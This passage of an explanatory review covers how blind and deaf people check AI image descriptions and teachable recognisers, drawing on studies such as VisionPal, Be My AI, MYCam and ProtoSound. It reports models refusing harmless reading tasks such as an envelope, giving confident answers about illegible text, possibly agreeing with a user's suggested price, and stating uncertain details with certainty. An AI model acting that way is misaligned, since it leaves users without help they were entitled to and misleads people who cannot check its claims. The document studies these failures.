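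In October 2026 Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, examined whether a model's answer rests on the right part of a VizWiz photo. A model that reads the expiry date off the wrong packet may be correct by luck today and wrong tomorrow. Their method hides different regions of the photo in turn and records how much the answer changes, which shows which regions the answer depended on. They then compare those regions with the area that people had marked as relevant:

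overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, Gemma 3 4B reached 0.45 and Qwen2.5-VL 3B reached 0.43, even though the models tended to answer correctly. These scores don't reflect the models alone, because the method needs separate software to divide the photo into regions, and changing that software raised Gemma's score from 0.38 to 0.45. Azim and colleagues say they cannot yet attribute the low scores to the models.

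*Focus Where It Counts* (2026) presents a model that ranks the things in a scene by their importance to people with low vision, but the model does worse on dark photos. Its ranking score was 0.79 on VizWiz photos and 0.63 on 50 dark pictures that the researchers picked by hand. The wording of its descriptions suffered less, so a user could hear a fluent description of a dark room that put the wrong things first.

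Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026. The CLIP results are for models from 2021 to 2023, the Copenhagen results are for small downloadable models mainly from 2024, and the 75% and 98% from Garg and colleagues are for commercial models from the spring of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so error rates on the same photos are probably lower. GPT-4.1 already scored 98.5% on good photos, so nearly all of the possible improvement in naming products was on poor ones, where a new test would be most useful. The photos and labels are public, but repeating the work would require reading several thousand captions by hand.

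### Better photos or better models

Developers of apps for blind people have mostly tried to get users to take better pictures. Seeing AI beeps as an object or a barcode comes into view, and Be My AI comments on a photo after the user takes it and may suggest taking another. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 14 people described positive experiences with the beeps and 27 described mixed or negative ones. For Be My AI's feedback, 26 were positive and 21 were mixed or negative. Two thirds of those who answered called taking a good photo the hardest part of the process. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo was not good enough. One respondent, pointing out that many users have been blind since birth, wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

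Guidance also takes time. Nearly half of the respondents needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most needed two or three photos. A sighted person reads the front of a tin in about a second. Since equal access includes comparable effort, an app that reaches 98% accuracy by requiring a third photo only replaces part of the disadvantage in accuracy with one in effort. Some people cannot make that extra effort at all. Respondents with other disabilities mentioned trouble holding the phone steady or turning it to the right angle, and one technique for avoiding blur was to control one's breathing.

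On the other hand, a model can only use what the camera recorded. Rotation loses no information, and software could try a picture in all four orientations without involving the user. Blur makes fine print unreadable before it hides a large logo, so a model can often still name the brand but not the flavour. Bad framing leaves out part of the object, and a model can only guess the missing part from what it learned in training. GPT-4.1 correctly completed "Tid" to Tide, but the same sort of inference led it to identify a cropped Sprite as Dr Pepper.

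When a sighted person can still identify the product in a photo, it is up to developers to improve the model. Garg and colleagues suggest training models on pairs of pictures, one clean and one deliberately blurred, cropped or turned, so that both produce the same answer. Their results also show that a general precaution may not be enough. Molmo's developers had already trained it on overlapping pieces of pictures, which should help with cropped objects, yet bad framing alone cut its accuracy from 87% to 50%. Outsiders can do this training more thoroughly with downloadable models, because companies allow only limited adjustments to commercial ones, but the downloadable models did much worse on poor photos to begin with.

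They also propose first repairing the picture with software that fills in the missing parts. This is riskier because any brand name the software fills in is a guess, which the model would then read as if it were printed on the box. It is safer if the software produces several different repairs and the model reports only what they have in common.

Training cannot help a model read a label that the photo didn't capture, and more than half of the 265 medicine photos in the earlier check were illegible to people. In those cases, the model needs to tell the user that the photo failed and what to change. To do that, it must judge the quality of the photo, which may be possible. *Lost in Read-out* (2026), a November study of three small Qwen3.5 models, found that the models' internal numbers closely match human ratings of picture quality, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the middle layers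 of the part that processes the image. Most of that information is still present in the last layer, so most of the loss happens when the model turns it into an answer. The study used a general collection of rated photos, and no one has yet shown that the same signal identifies the bad photos in VizWiz.

An app that combined the two approaches would use the legible part of a poor photo and ask for help only with the rest. For the tin of beans, it might report that the brand is Great Value and the contents are beans, that the variety is too blurred to read, and that moving the phone a little further back should make it legible.

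## Checking an AI description without seeing the picture

If an app read out only the legible part of a label and flagged the rest as unreadable, its user would have to guess much less. The apps blind people have used so far seldom do this, so users have to judge for themselves which answers to believe.

### Two weeks with VisionPal

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, built an app called VisionPal to see how well OpenAI's GPT-4o served blind people in daily life. VisionPal works much like Seeing AI. The user takes a photo, hears a one-sentence description and can then ask questions about the picture. Twenty blind and low-vision people, all with experience of such apps, used it for two weeks in late 2024 and made 551 entries.

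The researchers checked the descriptions against the photos. A description scored 3 if it contained no hallucination (a detail with no basis in the picture), 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more than one. The average score was 2.9, and about 92% of descriptions scored 3.

Answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that the photo contained enough information to answer 549 of them.

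| What happened to the question | All 549 | The 156 about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct, nothing false | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Wrong, at least in part | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Refused | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored, or the system failed to respond | 4.0% | 6.4% |

These percentages include questions that got no answer. VisionPal answered 468 questions, and 26% of those answers were at least partly wrong. For text and graphics, the figure was 54 out of 118, or 46%.

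The contrast with the first descriptions makes sense because a single sentence leaves little room for error, and the model can fill it with whatever is most obvious in the photo. A follow-up question is about the detail the user needs, which is often in small print. The score of 2.9 is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise a medicine bottle, but weak evidence that it could read the dose. VisionPal confused doses such as 100 mg and 200 mg, and gave wrong cooking times and a wrong address, all of which were plausible answers.

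Most of GPT-4o's refusals concerned material it treated as sensitive, and even these were inconsistent. One participant got a full reading of a letter about his salary, while another could not get VisionPal to read an envelope. When text was illegible, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway, so refusals were not a reliable sign of text the model could not read.

Participants rated their trust in the information from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 5 (extremely trustworthy). The average was 3.76, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy". Of the 446 entries with a rating, only 26 got a 1 or a 2, typically because the participant had noticed the mistake at once. For example, one man asked VisionPal whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The answer was no, but a friend with him could see the mould.

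An error can lower a trust rating only if the user notices it. Conversations averaged fewer than two questions each, so the 122 wrong answers were probably spread over far more than 26 entries. Some of those entries had no rating, but many others probably got a good one.

Trust also rose with accuracy. In an earlier diary study by the same group, an older captioning model matched a human description in only 32% of entries, and participants rated their trust at 2.43 out of 4. VisionPal's trust rating, converted to that scale, was 3.07. One VisionPal participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of correct answers.

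The diaries may contain fewer risky or private tasks than ordinary life, because the researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on VisionPal alone and participants knew the researchers would see their photos. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones probably misread less.

### What users could control in Be My AI

A user who doubts an answer could try to steer the system towards a better one. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works with Be My AI. In a lab at the University of Maryland, they taught 11 blind people several ways to shape its answers. The participants then used the app in their own lives for ten days and kept diaries. The study covers 55 interactions from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

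Be My AI did not accept a question with the first photo, so a woman looking for her keys had to listen to a description of the room before she could ask about them. In the diaries, the median interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Participants could shorten the answers by asking for less detail, stating their purpose, or splitting a task into smaller questions. But the app did not store preferences, so they had to start again with each new photo session.

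The AI also gave positions relative to the picture, such as "top left of the image", which is little use to someone who doesn't know what the picture contains. One participant, using an app made for blind people, had to explain that she was blind before she got positions relative to nearby objects. When a photo was bad, the AI gave generic advice, such as to hold the camera steady, even if the problem was that half the object was out of the frame.

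One technique from the lab was to describe an object's appearance so that the app could find it, such as keys with a round green keychain. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea, but it appeared in only 6.6% of diary interactions. People often did not know what their own belongings looked like, and one woman was unsure how to describe her keychain.

Participants could also challenge an answer, but only if they suspected it was wrong. Be My AI read the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. The shopper found this unlikely and asked whether it was $69.99, and the app then gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had reprocessed the photo or simply agreed with him. Because his question included the price he expected, a model that tends to agree with users would have given the same reply whatever the label said. Asking it to read the price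 again, digit by digit, would at least have avoided suggesting an answer.

Users counted 83% of the diary interactions with short follow-up questions as successful. These interactions made up 82% of the total. But success here means only that the user was satisfied. In the lab, one woman gave the feedback "helpful" although she could not find the door from the app's answers alone. In the diaries, a few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which are hard to check by other means.

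### How blind people check an answer

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of checking, based on interviews with 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI. Most advised newcomers to learn what an app gets wrong by first playing with it where mistakes would do no harm. One man tried Be My AI in a bar he knew well and heard it list brands the bar did not sell. Others had learned to correct common slips without thinking, such as "dot corn" at the end of a web address.

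This works because the user already knows roughly what the answer should be. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), checking was also easiest for people with background knowledge, and one participant caught a wrong measurement only through knowing the subject. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues describe a woman who asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". She knew the salad couldn't be that old, but she would have had no reason to doubt a date that was wrong by three days. Users can therefore catch absurd answers from prior knowledge but will often miss plausible ones, and this knowledge helps least when they most need the information.

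People also check descriptions with their other senses. One participant interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the tin. Another rejected the description "ice pop" for a packet because he could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. A third doubted that a shirt was light blue because the fabric felt like his lavender one. But touch cannot confirm a printed dose or date.

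For important matters, many people ask a sighted person. Some plan ahead and call someone they trust, and others ask in passing during a conversation, as when one participant asked a driver what colour her shirt was. This is usually the most reliable check, but it means giving up the independence and privacy that lead people to use an app.

The fourth method is to compare sources. Participants photographed the same thing with several apps, used an old scanner as well as a phone, or searched online for an unfamiliar brand to see whether it existed. One participant used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, so that family could call in an emergency. The participant checked the number by dialling it and reached the school counsellor instead.

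Few tasks allow such a clean test. When two apps disagreed about whether an object in a room was a clock or a hat, the participant learned only that at least one was wrong. The online search would not have caught the box of Sprite Zero that three models took for Pepsi, because Pepsi is a real brand. Agreement between apps can also mislead. Suppose two apps each misread 5% of labels. If their errors were unrelated, they would both misread about one label in 400, so agreement would be strong evidence. If both run on similar models, as the most popular tools in the survey by Garg and colleagues did, they will mostly misread the same labels, and the second app adds little evidence.

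People do not always check most where errors are most common. In the Maryland study, participants checked least when the app read text, and generally accepted a reading that fitted their expectations. One assumed that the app "would not invent information" that was not on a package. In the VisionPal diaries, text and graphics had the highest rate of wrong answers. Participants took more care with medicine labels and medical reports, which several would not trust to a single AI tool.

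### About half of the errors

Interviews cannot show how many errors people miss, because nobody can report an error they did not notice. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured this directly. They sent each of 12 blind and low-vision people an iPhone and 15 supermarket products to use at home, and watched through a camera in smart glasses. The phone ran URCam, a recognition app the researchers had trained on those products. Participants picked up an object, photographed it, heard a label and decided whether the label was right. When its confidence was low, the app returned "Don't know".

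On average, participants caught only half of the errors. They turned the objects, changed the background and moved the phone closer or further away, mostly to get past the "Don't know" answers. When they repeated the task, they decided faster, but the share of errors they caught did not change significantly. They also became less sure of their judgments, mainly because the app gave inconsistent results for similar objects. The objects included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and two flavours of the same sparkling water.

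Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement with practice, and the one-half figure will not hold for every task. Similar cans are hard to tell apart by hand, so people might catch more errors with more distinctive objects. But the experiment was easier than daily life in other ways. Participants knew that the app would make mistakes, knew all 15 possible answers and had nothing to do except look for errors, so they were more vigilant than someone cooking dinner would be.

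If VisionPal's users also caught half of the wrong answers, their undetected error rate on questions about text and graphics was about 17%.

### When no check is available

For some pictures, none of the four methods helps much. A chart in a report has no texture or smell, the reader often has no idea what the numbers should be, and there may be nobody to ask. Elavsky and Bearfield use the term "compelled reliance" for this situation. Their wage-theft chart was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, but the records of it also show how little a reader could learn by questioning the model.

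The original chart misspelled one of its sources as "EPF". Claude's first description gave the organisation's correct name beside the wrong initials, without mentioning the mistake. The bars in the original hang downwards to suggest money lost, but neither model's first description mentioned this. At the end, Elavsky and Bearfield asked both models follow-up questions that a blind reader would have had no reason to ask. When they told ChatGPT that its description was inaccurate and asked what was missing, it mentioned the downward bars and other omitted features for the first time. When they questioned Claude, it listed some points it was unsure about, all of which it had earlier stated with great certainty.

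Elavsky and Bearfield suggest older aids where they exist, such as the table of data behind the chart, the data turned into sound, or a description by the person who made the chart. The reader can compare any of these with the model's description. A table is the most useful, because a screen reader can read out the exact figures and the user can do without the model's description. However, publishers would have to supply the table, and a chart that has circulated as a picture usually no longer comes with its data.

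### Why a heat map does not help

Developers often use heat maps to judge whether to trust an image recogniser. Grad-CAM is a common way to make these maps for recognisers that choose a label.

1. The network turns the photo into a stack of coarse grids, often 14 squares by 14. Each grid records how strongly one pattern that the network has learned, such as a curved edge or red lettering, appears in each part of the photo.
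2. The software takes the network's score for one label, say "Pepsi", and calculates how much that score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly.
3. It averages those changes over each grid. The average is the grid's weight, which is positive if the pattern counted towards "Pepsi" and negative if it counted against.
4. For each square, it multiplies the value in every grid by that grid's weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.
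5. It enlarges the totals to the size of the photo and lays them over it as colours, usually with red for the highest.

With weights w and grid values a, the fourth step is

heat in a square = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Suppose there were only two grids, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A square with the values 5 and 1 would get 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.7 and glow red. A square with the values 1 and 4 would get 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4, which becomes zero, so it would stay dark.

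Grad-CAM uses a coloured overlay to mark the parts of a photo that mattered most to a label. A sighted viewer can check the label by looking at what lies under the red patch. If the label names a product, a patch over the logo makes it at least plausible, while a patch over the tablecloth means something has gone wrong. A screen reader cannot use the overlay. Software could put it into words, but from the overlay alone it could say only something like "the upper left of the photo mattered most". To report what is in the upper left, the software would need another description of the picture, which the user cannot check either. Grad-CAM also explains one label at a time, whereas a model like GPT-4o may produce a paragraph with dozens of separate claims.

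Choudhury points out that methods that show pieces of the original picture as evidence also exclude blind people, for the same reason. Choudhury found ten relevant papers, five of them through the systematic search. Three of those five appeared at ASSETS, the main conference on computing and accessibility. Many of the papers Choudhury rejected used "explainable" in an unrelated sense or mentioned AI explanations only as background. Choudhury left the terms "uncertainty" and "trust" out of the search because they returned too many results to check. The papers Choudhury discusses include interviews by Alharbi and colleagues and an experiment by Hong and Kacorri. Both studies record how blind people cope with errors, but neither tests a new kind of explanation.

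### Spoken reasons, confidence scores and touch

The simplest replacement for a heat map is an explanation in words, which a blind person can hear or read in Braille. An app might explain that it identified a box as Pepsi because of a blue background and part of a round logo. The user could check this against what they know, such as that the box came from a shelf of lemonade. But Choudhury warns that such explanations are slow to listen to and may focus on the wrong details or be false. The model that misread the picture also writes the explanation, so a wrong answer can come with a convincing justification. A spoken explanation helps most when it mentions something the user can test, such as the shape of a bottle or the position of a button.

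References to a source have a similar weakness. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool for reading scientific documents that points to the parts of the document each answer draws on. Its developers say these references do not establish that an answer is correct. Nor do they show that a blind reader could practically check an answer by opening the stored data or returning to the original PDF.

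When Alharbi and colleagues asked participants about confidence scores, opinions were mixed. One participant, whose app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, thought that "10% rattlesnake" would at least have been more informative. Another said that a score of 80% on a scanned letter would be a cue to find a human reader. Others did not want to spend time on numbers, and one doubted that software could rate its own accuracy without access to the original document. The researchers did not test a scoring system, so these were reactions to the idea of one. Choudhury writes that existing apps tend to rely on uncertainty percentages, citing Alharbi and colleagues, but Alharbi and colleagues reported that commercial apps did not include confidence ratings.

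A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 95% of those marked "95%" are right. A blind user could then set a stricter threshold for a medicine than for a shirt. Hong and Kacorri's experiment used a crude threshold, with URCam withholding its least confident results. The wrong labels that participants heard were therefore rated fairly confident, and participants still missed many of them. A single score is also a poor fit for a long description, because it does not show the listener which claim to doubt. For example, a paragraph might correctly report that the picture is a bar chart but get the highest bar wrong.

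ImageExplorer, a research system, lets blind people explore a picture by touch, in layers, instead of hearing one caption. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), this made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. The likely reason is that someone who explores the picture and finds no dog has grounds to doubt a caption that mentions one. However, software also decides what the user finds at each spot, so touch exploration can expose contradictions but not errors that appear in every layer. More scepticism also helps only if people doubt the claims that are wrong.

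### Showing where nine descriptions disagree

Blind people already compare descriptions from different apps, and the prototype in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) automates the comparison. It sends a picture three times to each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into single facts, groups those about the same thing and merges them into one text. In the merged text for a living room, the table top might be marble according to five descriptions, glass according to three and wood according to one. A short summary lists the points of agreement, the conflicts and the details that appear in only some descriptions.

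Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures, most of them from VizWiz. For three pictures they heard a single description, for three they got a list of all nine descriptions, and for three they got the merged text and the summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning a false claim, a guess the picture could not support, or an opinion. The researchers then checked the claims against the pictures.

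| Over 45 trials in each column | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that participants caught | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unsupported guesses that they caught | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims that they wrongly doubted | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions that they pointed out | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Other comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average rating of reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

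People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged text and summary as with a single description, though that total includes false alarms and opinions. The number of false claims and unsupported guesses they flagged rose from 18 to 91, about fivefold. Participants were also slightly more accurate with the merged version. Excluding opinions and other comments, 22% of the claims they flagged in a single description were sound, compared with about 13% in the merged version.

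None of these figures is the share of errors that participants caught. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so someone could catch five times as many errors while also hearing several times as many. Chen and colleagues do not report how many errors participants missed, so their results cannot be compared directly with the one-half that Hong and Kacorri found.

Participants who had only one description most often doubted it because it lacked detail (13 of 24 cases) or used hedging words like "appears to be" (5 cases). Neither is a good sign of error. One woman judged a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. This gives developers an incentive to hide uncertainty, because users may trust an app that admits doubt less than an equally unreliable one that sounds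 sure. When participants had several descriptions, they almost always relied on inconsistencies between them, which accounted for 112 of the 118 claims they flagged in the merged version.

Inconsistency is a better clue, but it can make people doubt correct details, and agreement can wrongly reassure them. One participant doubted that a map showed Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it, but they were right. Another said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed. For the box of Sprite Zero, a summary of the four models' captions would have reported that three identified it as Pepsi and one as Dr Pepper. A careful user would have noticed the conflict and taken another photo, but a hurried one might have accepted the majority answer.

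Chen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pictures, so it was reasonable for participants' trust to fall. They did not include clear, easy photos, on which the best models make few mistakes. With those photos, a tool that makes people doubt more could lead them to answer fewer questions correctly, and the experiment gives no estimate of this effect.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Thirteen found the list of nine descriptions too much to take in, because screen reader users hear descriptions one at a time and have to remember them all. The summary reduces that work, but a sighted person can still check the same picture at a glance. Sending each photo to three companies also exposes it to more strangers, which matters for a prescription or a bank letter. Participants also tried the prototype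 on 18 pictures they chose, 14 of which involved high stakes, such as healthcare, stock prices and kitchen appliances. One woman wanted to use it to follow the path of an approaching tornado, but four minutes per picture might be too slow for that.

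## Teaching a recogniser with photos or sounds the user cannot check

A general model learns from other people's pictures and sounds, so it can recognise keys and doorbells only as types. It can tell a blind woman that a photo shows a bunch of keys, but not whether they are hers or her flatmate's. The sound alerts built into Android phones and iPhones started with the same limit. They cover common noises such as running water and barking dogs, but deaf and hard-of-hearing people have also asked for alerts for their own cat, their own child or a partner calling their name.

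A teachable recogniser learns from examples the user supplies. Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues (2017) blamed the poor results of general recognisers on training photos taken by sighted people. In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers*, they had blind people train a phone app with a few snapshots of each object and a name of their own choosing. For some participants, the app then identified the objects more than 90% of the time.

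Teaching a recogniser with photos or recordings assumes the user can check the examples and delete the bad ones. A blind person cannot do that with photos, and many deaf people cannot do it with recordings.

### Averaging a few examples

Prototype classification is a simple way to learn from a handful of examples by averaging them. *ProtoSound* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses it in a sound recogniser for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

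1. Developers first train a network on many hours of ordinary sounds. The network turns any recording into a vector, and similar sounds get similar vectors.
2. The user makes a few recordings of each sound and labels them.
3. The software averages the vectors for each label. The average is the prototype of that sound.
4. When a new sound occurs, the software turns it into a vector, measures the distance to every prototype and picks the label of the nearest.

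A few recordings are enough because the network doesn't change when the user adds a sound. The five-image remedy for CLIP used the same method with pictures.

A new sound always has a nearest prototype, even if it is a sneeze and the user has only recorded kitchen appliances. ProtoSound therefore compares the distance to the nearest prototype, d₁, with the distance to the second nearest, d₂:

R = d₁ / d₂

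If R is 0.6 or less, the app announces the label. Otherwise it treats the sound as unknown and ignores it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector had only two values. Three recordings of a doorbell come out as (9, 5), (8, 7) and (7, 6), so the doorbell's prototype is their average, (8, 6). Three recordings of a microwave's beep average (3, 10). The doorbell then rings while the phone is in the next room, and the sound comes out as (6, 7). Its distance from the doorbell's prototype is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, and its distance from the microwave's is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. R is 0.53, so the app correctly announces the doorbell.

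Now suppose the user pressed the button too late on the third recording and caught only silence, whose vector is (1, 0). The doorbell's prototype moves from (8, 6) to (6, 4).

| Doorbell recordings | New sound | Distance to doorbell | Distance to microwave | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | Doorbell, next room (6, 7) | 2.24 | 4.24 | 0.53 | Doorbell |
| Three good | Fan (3, 1) | 7.07 | 9.00 | 0.79 | Ignored |
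| Two good, one silent | Doorbell, next room (6, 7) | 3.00 | 4.24 | 0.71 | Ignored |
| Two good, one silent | Fan (3, 1) | 4.24 | 9.00 | 0.47 | Doorbell |

If one doorbell recording doesn't contain the ring, the app misses the real doorbell and sends the user to the door when the fan comes on. A photo that misses the object causes similar errors. If one of three pictures of the keys shows only the kitchen table, the prototype built from those pictures moves towards the table, and the app becomes more likely to recognise other things on the table as keys.

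More examples soften the blow. Replacing one good example with a bad one moves the prototype by

(bad vector − good vector) / number of examples

With five recordings instead of three, the doorbell's prototype would move by 1.2 in each direction instead of 2. The app would recognise the doorbell again (R = 0.55), but it would still narrowly accept the fan (R = 0.597). The user would have to find the silent recording and delete it.

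### MYCam and three bags of crisps

MYCam is an iPhone app that gives blind people some idea of what is in their training photos. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues describe it in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022). They built it because participants in the 2017 study wanted to know whether their photos were any good, which part of a packet carried the label and how far away to hold the phone. Users take 30 photos of each object to train it. Rather than averaging these examples, MYCam starts with a network trained on general pictures and adjusts only the last layer, which converts the vector into a score for each name.

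The app comments on the photos through seven measures, which Hong and colleagues call descriptors.

| Descriptor | How the app estimates it |
|---|---|
| Object too small | The object fills less than an eighth of the picture |
| Object cropped | The object's outline box touches the edge of the picture |
| Blur | The picture has few sharp edges |
| Hand in photo | A hand covers more than 0.3% of the picture |
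| Variety of size | How much the phone's position varied |
| Variety of sides | How many sides of the object the user photographed |
| Variety of background | How much the phone's position or angle varied |

MYCam checks each photo for the four faults and announces any it finds right after the photo is taken. After the thirtieth photo, it gives the share of photos with each fault and a percentage for each kind of variety. The user then either accepts the set or retakes all 30 photos.

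Twelve blind people, aged 32 to 70, tried MYCam at home while a researcher watched by video. They taught it to tell apart bags of Fritos, Cheetos and Lay's, which are the same size and texture and weigh almost the same.

The descriptors were often wrong. A researcher judged the photos by eye, and the correlation between these judgments and the app's estimates ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Only three photos showed an object that was too small, and the app missed all three. Some estimates were indirect. For example, the app inferred background variety from the phone's movement, so 30 photos taken from different spots along one bare table could score well.

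A blind person can catch a few of these mistakes. One man knew his hand had not been in the photo when MYCam reported that it was, and he concluded that he couldn't have much confidence in the app's accuracy. MYCam uses separate software to detect hands and to recognise crisps, but he had no way of knowing that, and the false report about his hand was his only evidence about either.

Participants' photos improved in framing and variety. By the researcher's own coding, about 56% of their first photos cut off part of the bag, and by the ninetieth photo the figure was 37%. Backgrounds and the sides of the bag shown also became more varied from one bag to the next, but photos with blur or a hand in them became slightly more common. Five participants chose to retake a set after hearing the summary, and the app counted an average of 16 cropped photos out of 30 in the new sets, down from 20. Because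 all 12 participants heard the descriptors, the study cannot separate the effect of hearing them from that of practice.

The resulting recognisers were only moderately good, identifying 65% of the participants' own test photos, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three bags. They identified only 51% or 52% of test photos taken by other blind people, which supports the case for personal training, since a person's test photos resemble their training photos. Four of the five participants who retook a set ended up with a recogniser that did better on the pooled photos of all 12 participants. The scores for individuals are rough because people tested with very few photos, and one of the five used only three.

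Nine participants ran into recognition errors, and many could not explain them. One woman was satisfied with a recogniser that was right 40% of the time because she blamed her own teaching for its trouble with the Fritos. She may have been right, but she had no way to check, and users who blame themselves have little reason to complain to the developer.

Seven of the 12 participants found taking 30 photos tedious. The photos took an average of 144 seconds per object, compared with 65 seconds in the 2017 study, where participants did not have to listen to comments. The woman whose recogniser scored highest said "it took so much work to get that small amount of performance".

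Time alone doesn't explain the complaint. In *Revisiting Blind Photography in the Context of Teachable Object Recognizers*, Lee, Hong and colleagues tested an app that used sound and vibration to guide the user towards the object while the camera was still moving. Participants spent 10.3 seconds on each photo, more than twice as long as with MYCam, but said little about the time. They were correcting one thing and could feel the correction working. MYCam users had to keep several faults in mind, and "cropped" didn't tell them which way to move the phone. The hand warning also flags something that can be useful. The guidance software finds an object by its closeness to the user's hand, and blind people often use a hand to centre the object, although many don't want it in the final picture.

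Video might reduce the work further. Find My Things, an app that Morrison (2023) and colleagues at Microsoft designed with blind and low-vision people, asks for four short videos of an object and gives sound and vibration cues during filming. It then builds a recogniser on the phone within seconds and guides the user to the object. Morrison argues that teaching is worthwhile only if the benefit of personalisation balances the effort of giving examples. Keys may justify that effort more easily than a bag of crisps, because an ordinary app can often read the packet.

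Training on the phone also keeps the photos private. MYCam sent users' photos to a university server because its makers judged in 2022 that on-device training was not yet good enough. Videos are more likely than single photos to capture other people or papers on a desk, so where they are sent matters more.

### ProtoSound and its hearing testers

Jain and colleagues first surveyed 472 American Android users who relied on captions, hearing aids or similar technology. About a third used their phone's sound recognition several times a week, and 73% of those would have liked to record sounds of their own. Of all 472, 74% thought six sounds or fewer would be enough for a given place, and 71% were unwilling to spend 25 minutes recording.

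ProtoSound accordingly asks for five sounds per place and five one-second recordings of each. The user also records the ordinary background of the room, which the software mixes into examples from elsewhere:

adapted example = 0.7 × original + 0.3 × (new background − old background)

For example, this lets the app use a recording of a kitchen tap to recognise a tap in a café. For sounds that are hard to produce on demand, such as fire alarms and sirens, the app supplies recordings from a library.

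| Test of ProtoSound | Who made the recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of five sounds from 21 places | Hearing researchers | 88.9% |
| Five of each person's own sounds, one training recording each | Nine deaf or hard-of-hearing people, at home | 90.4% |
| Live use in 56 places | 19 hearing people | 87.4% |

In the test on researchers' recordings, plain prototypes without the background mixing scored 79.2%, and a network with an adjusted last layer, much like MYCam's, scored 70.6%. Personal examples also helped in the live test. For types of sound the network had already learned, such as door knocks, ProtoSound was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a general recogniser. For sounds new to the network, such as sliding furniture, ProtoSound was right 84.0% of the time.

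The 90.4% is the most relevant figure for deaf users, but it measures how often the app's answers matched the labels they gave. If someone records the wrong moment every time and labels each recording "egg cooker", the app can match one mistaken recording to another, and the match counts as correct. A hearing member of the team listened to these recordings and judged 94.5% of the labels correct. The person with the lowest score had used the label "egg cooker" for some recordings that did not contain that sound.

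Hearing people did the live test because someone had to listen and judge whether each alert was right. They rated 5,769 alerts but not the sounds the app missed, which are the errors a deaf user is least likely to notice. Of the 19 testers, 14 remembered missed sounds.

Although the hearing testers could play back and redo each recording, about 10% of their samples contained mistakes. Most of these lacked the named sound or included another sound, and others were too similar to a sound with a different label, such as chopping and knocking. Jain and colleagues warn that deaf and hard-of-hearing users may be unable to check a recording by listening to it, a problem they had already seen in the recordings from deaf people's homes.

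### What a waveform showed in a week of recording

Those home recordings came from *Toward User-Driven Sound Recognizer Personalization* (Goodman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of how deaf and hard-of-hearing people collect sounds. The researchers asked 14 people to record sounds around them for a week with an ordinary phone app, and told them not to ask anyone else about the quality of a recording. The app drew a waveform, a line that shows how loud the sound is from moment to moment.

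They made 677 recordings of 243 kinds of sound. Hearing researchers listened to 338 of them and heard the labelled sound in 92.0%. It was missing from 3.6%, and the other 4.4% were unclear, including one labelled "Oil and garlic". Nearly a quarter of all the recordings contained a quiet stretch of a second or longer.

Only 3.6% of the recordings were bad. But if bad recordings occurred independently at that rate, about one sound in six would have at least one among its five examples, and 60% of rooms with five sounds each would have at least one bad recording. The user would not know which recordings to redo.

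The waveform helped some participants. One woman saw an unexpected bump, realised she had caused it by touching the doorknob, and recorded the door again. A man who could not hear his recordings at all said that without the waveform he could not have known whether he was recording correctly. In other cases the waveform was misleading or showed too little to be useful. A woman who recorded a thunderstorm expected tall peaks for the thunder but saw a "blob of information", because the heavy rain was about as loud. Another woman put the phone against her purring cat and saw almost nothing. A participant with some hearing saw a seemingly empty waveform, but could just make out dripping water when they replayed the sound.

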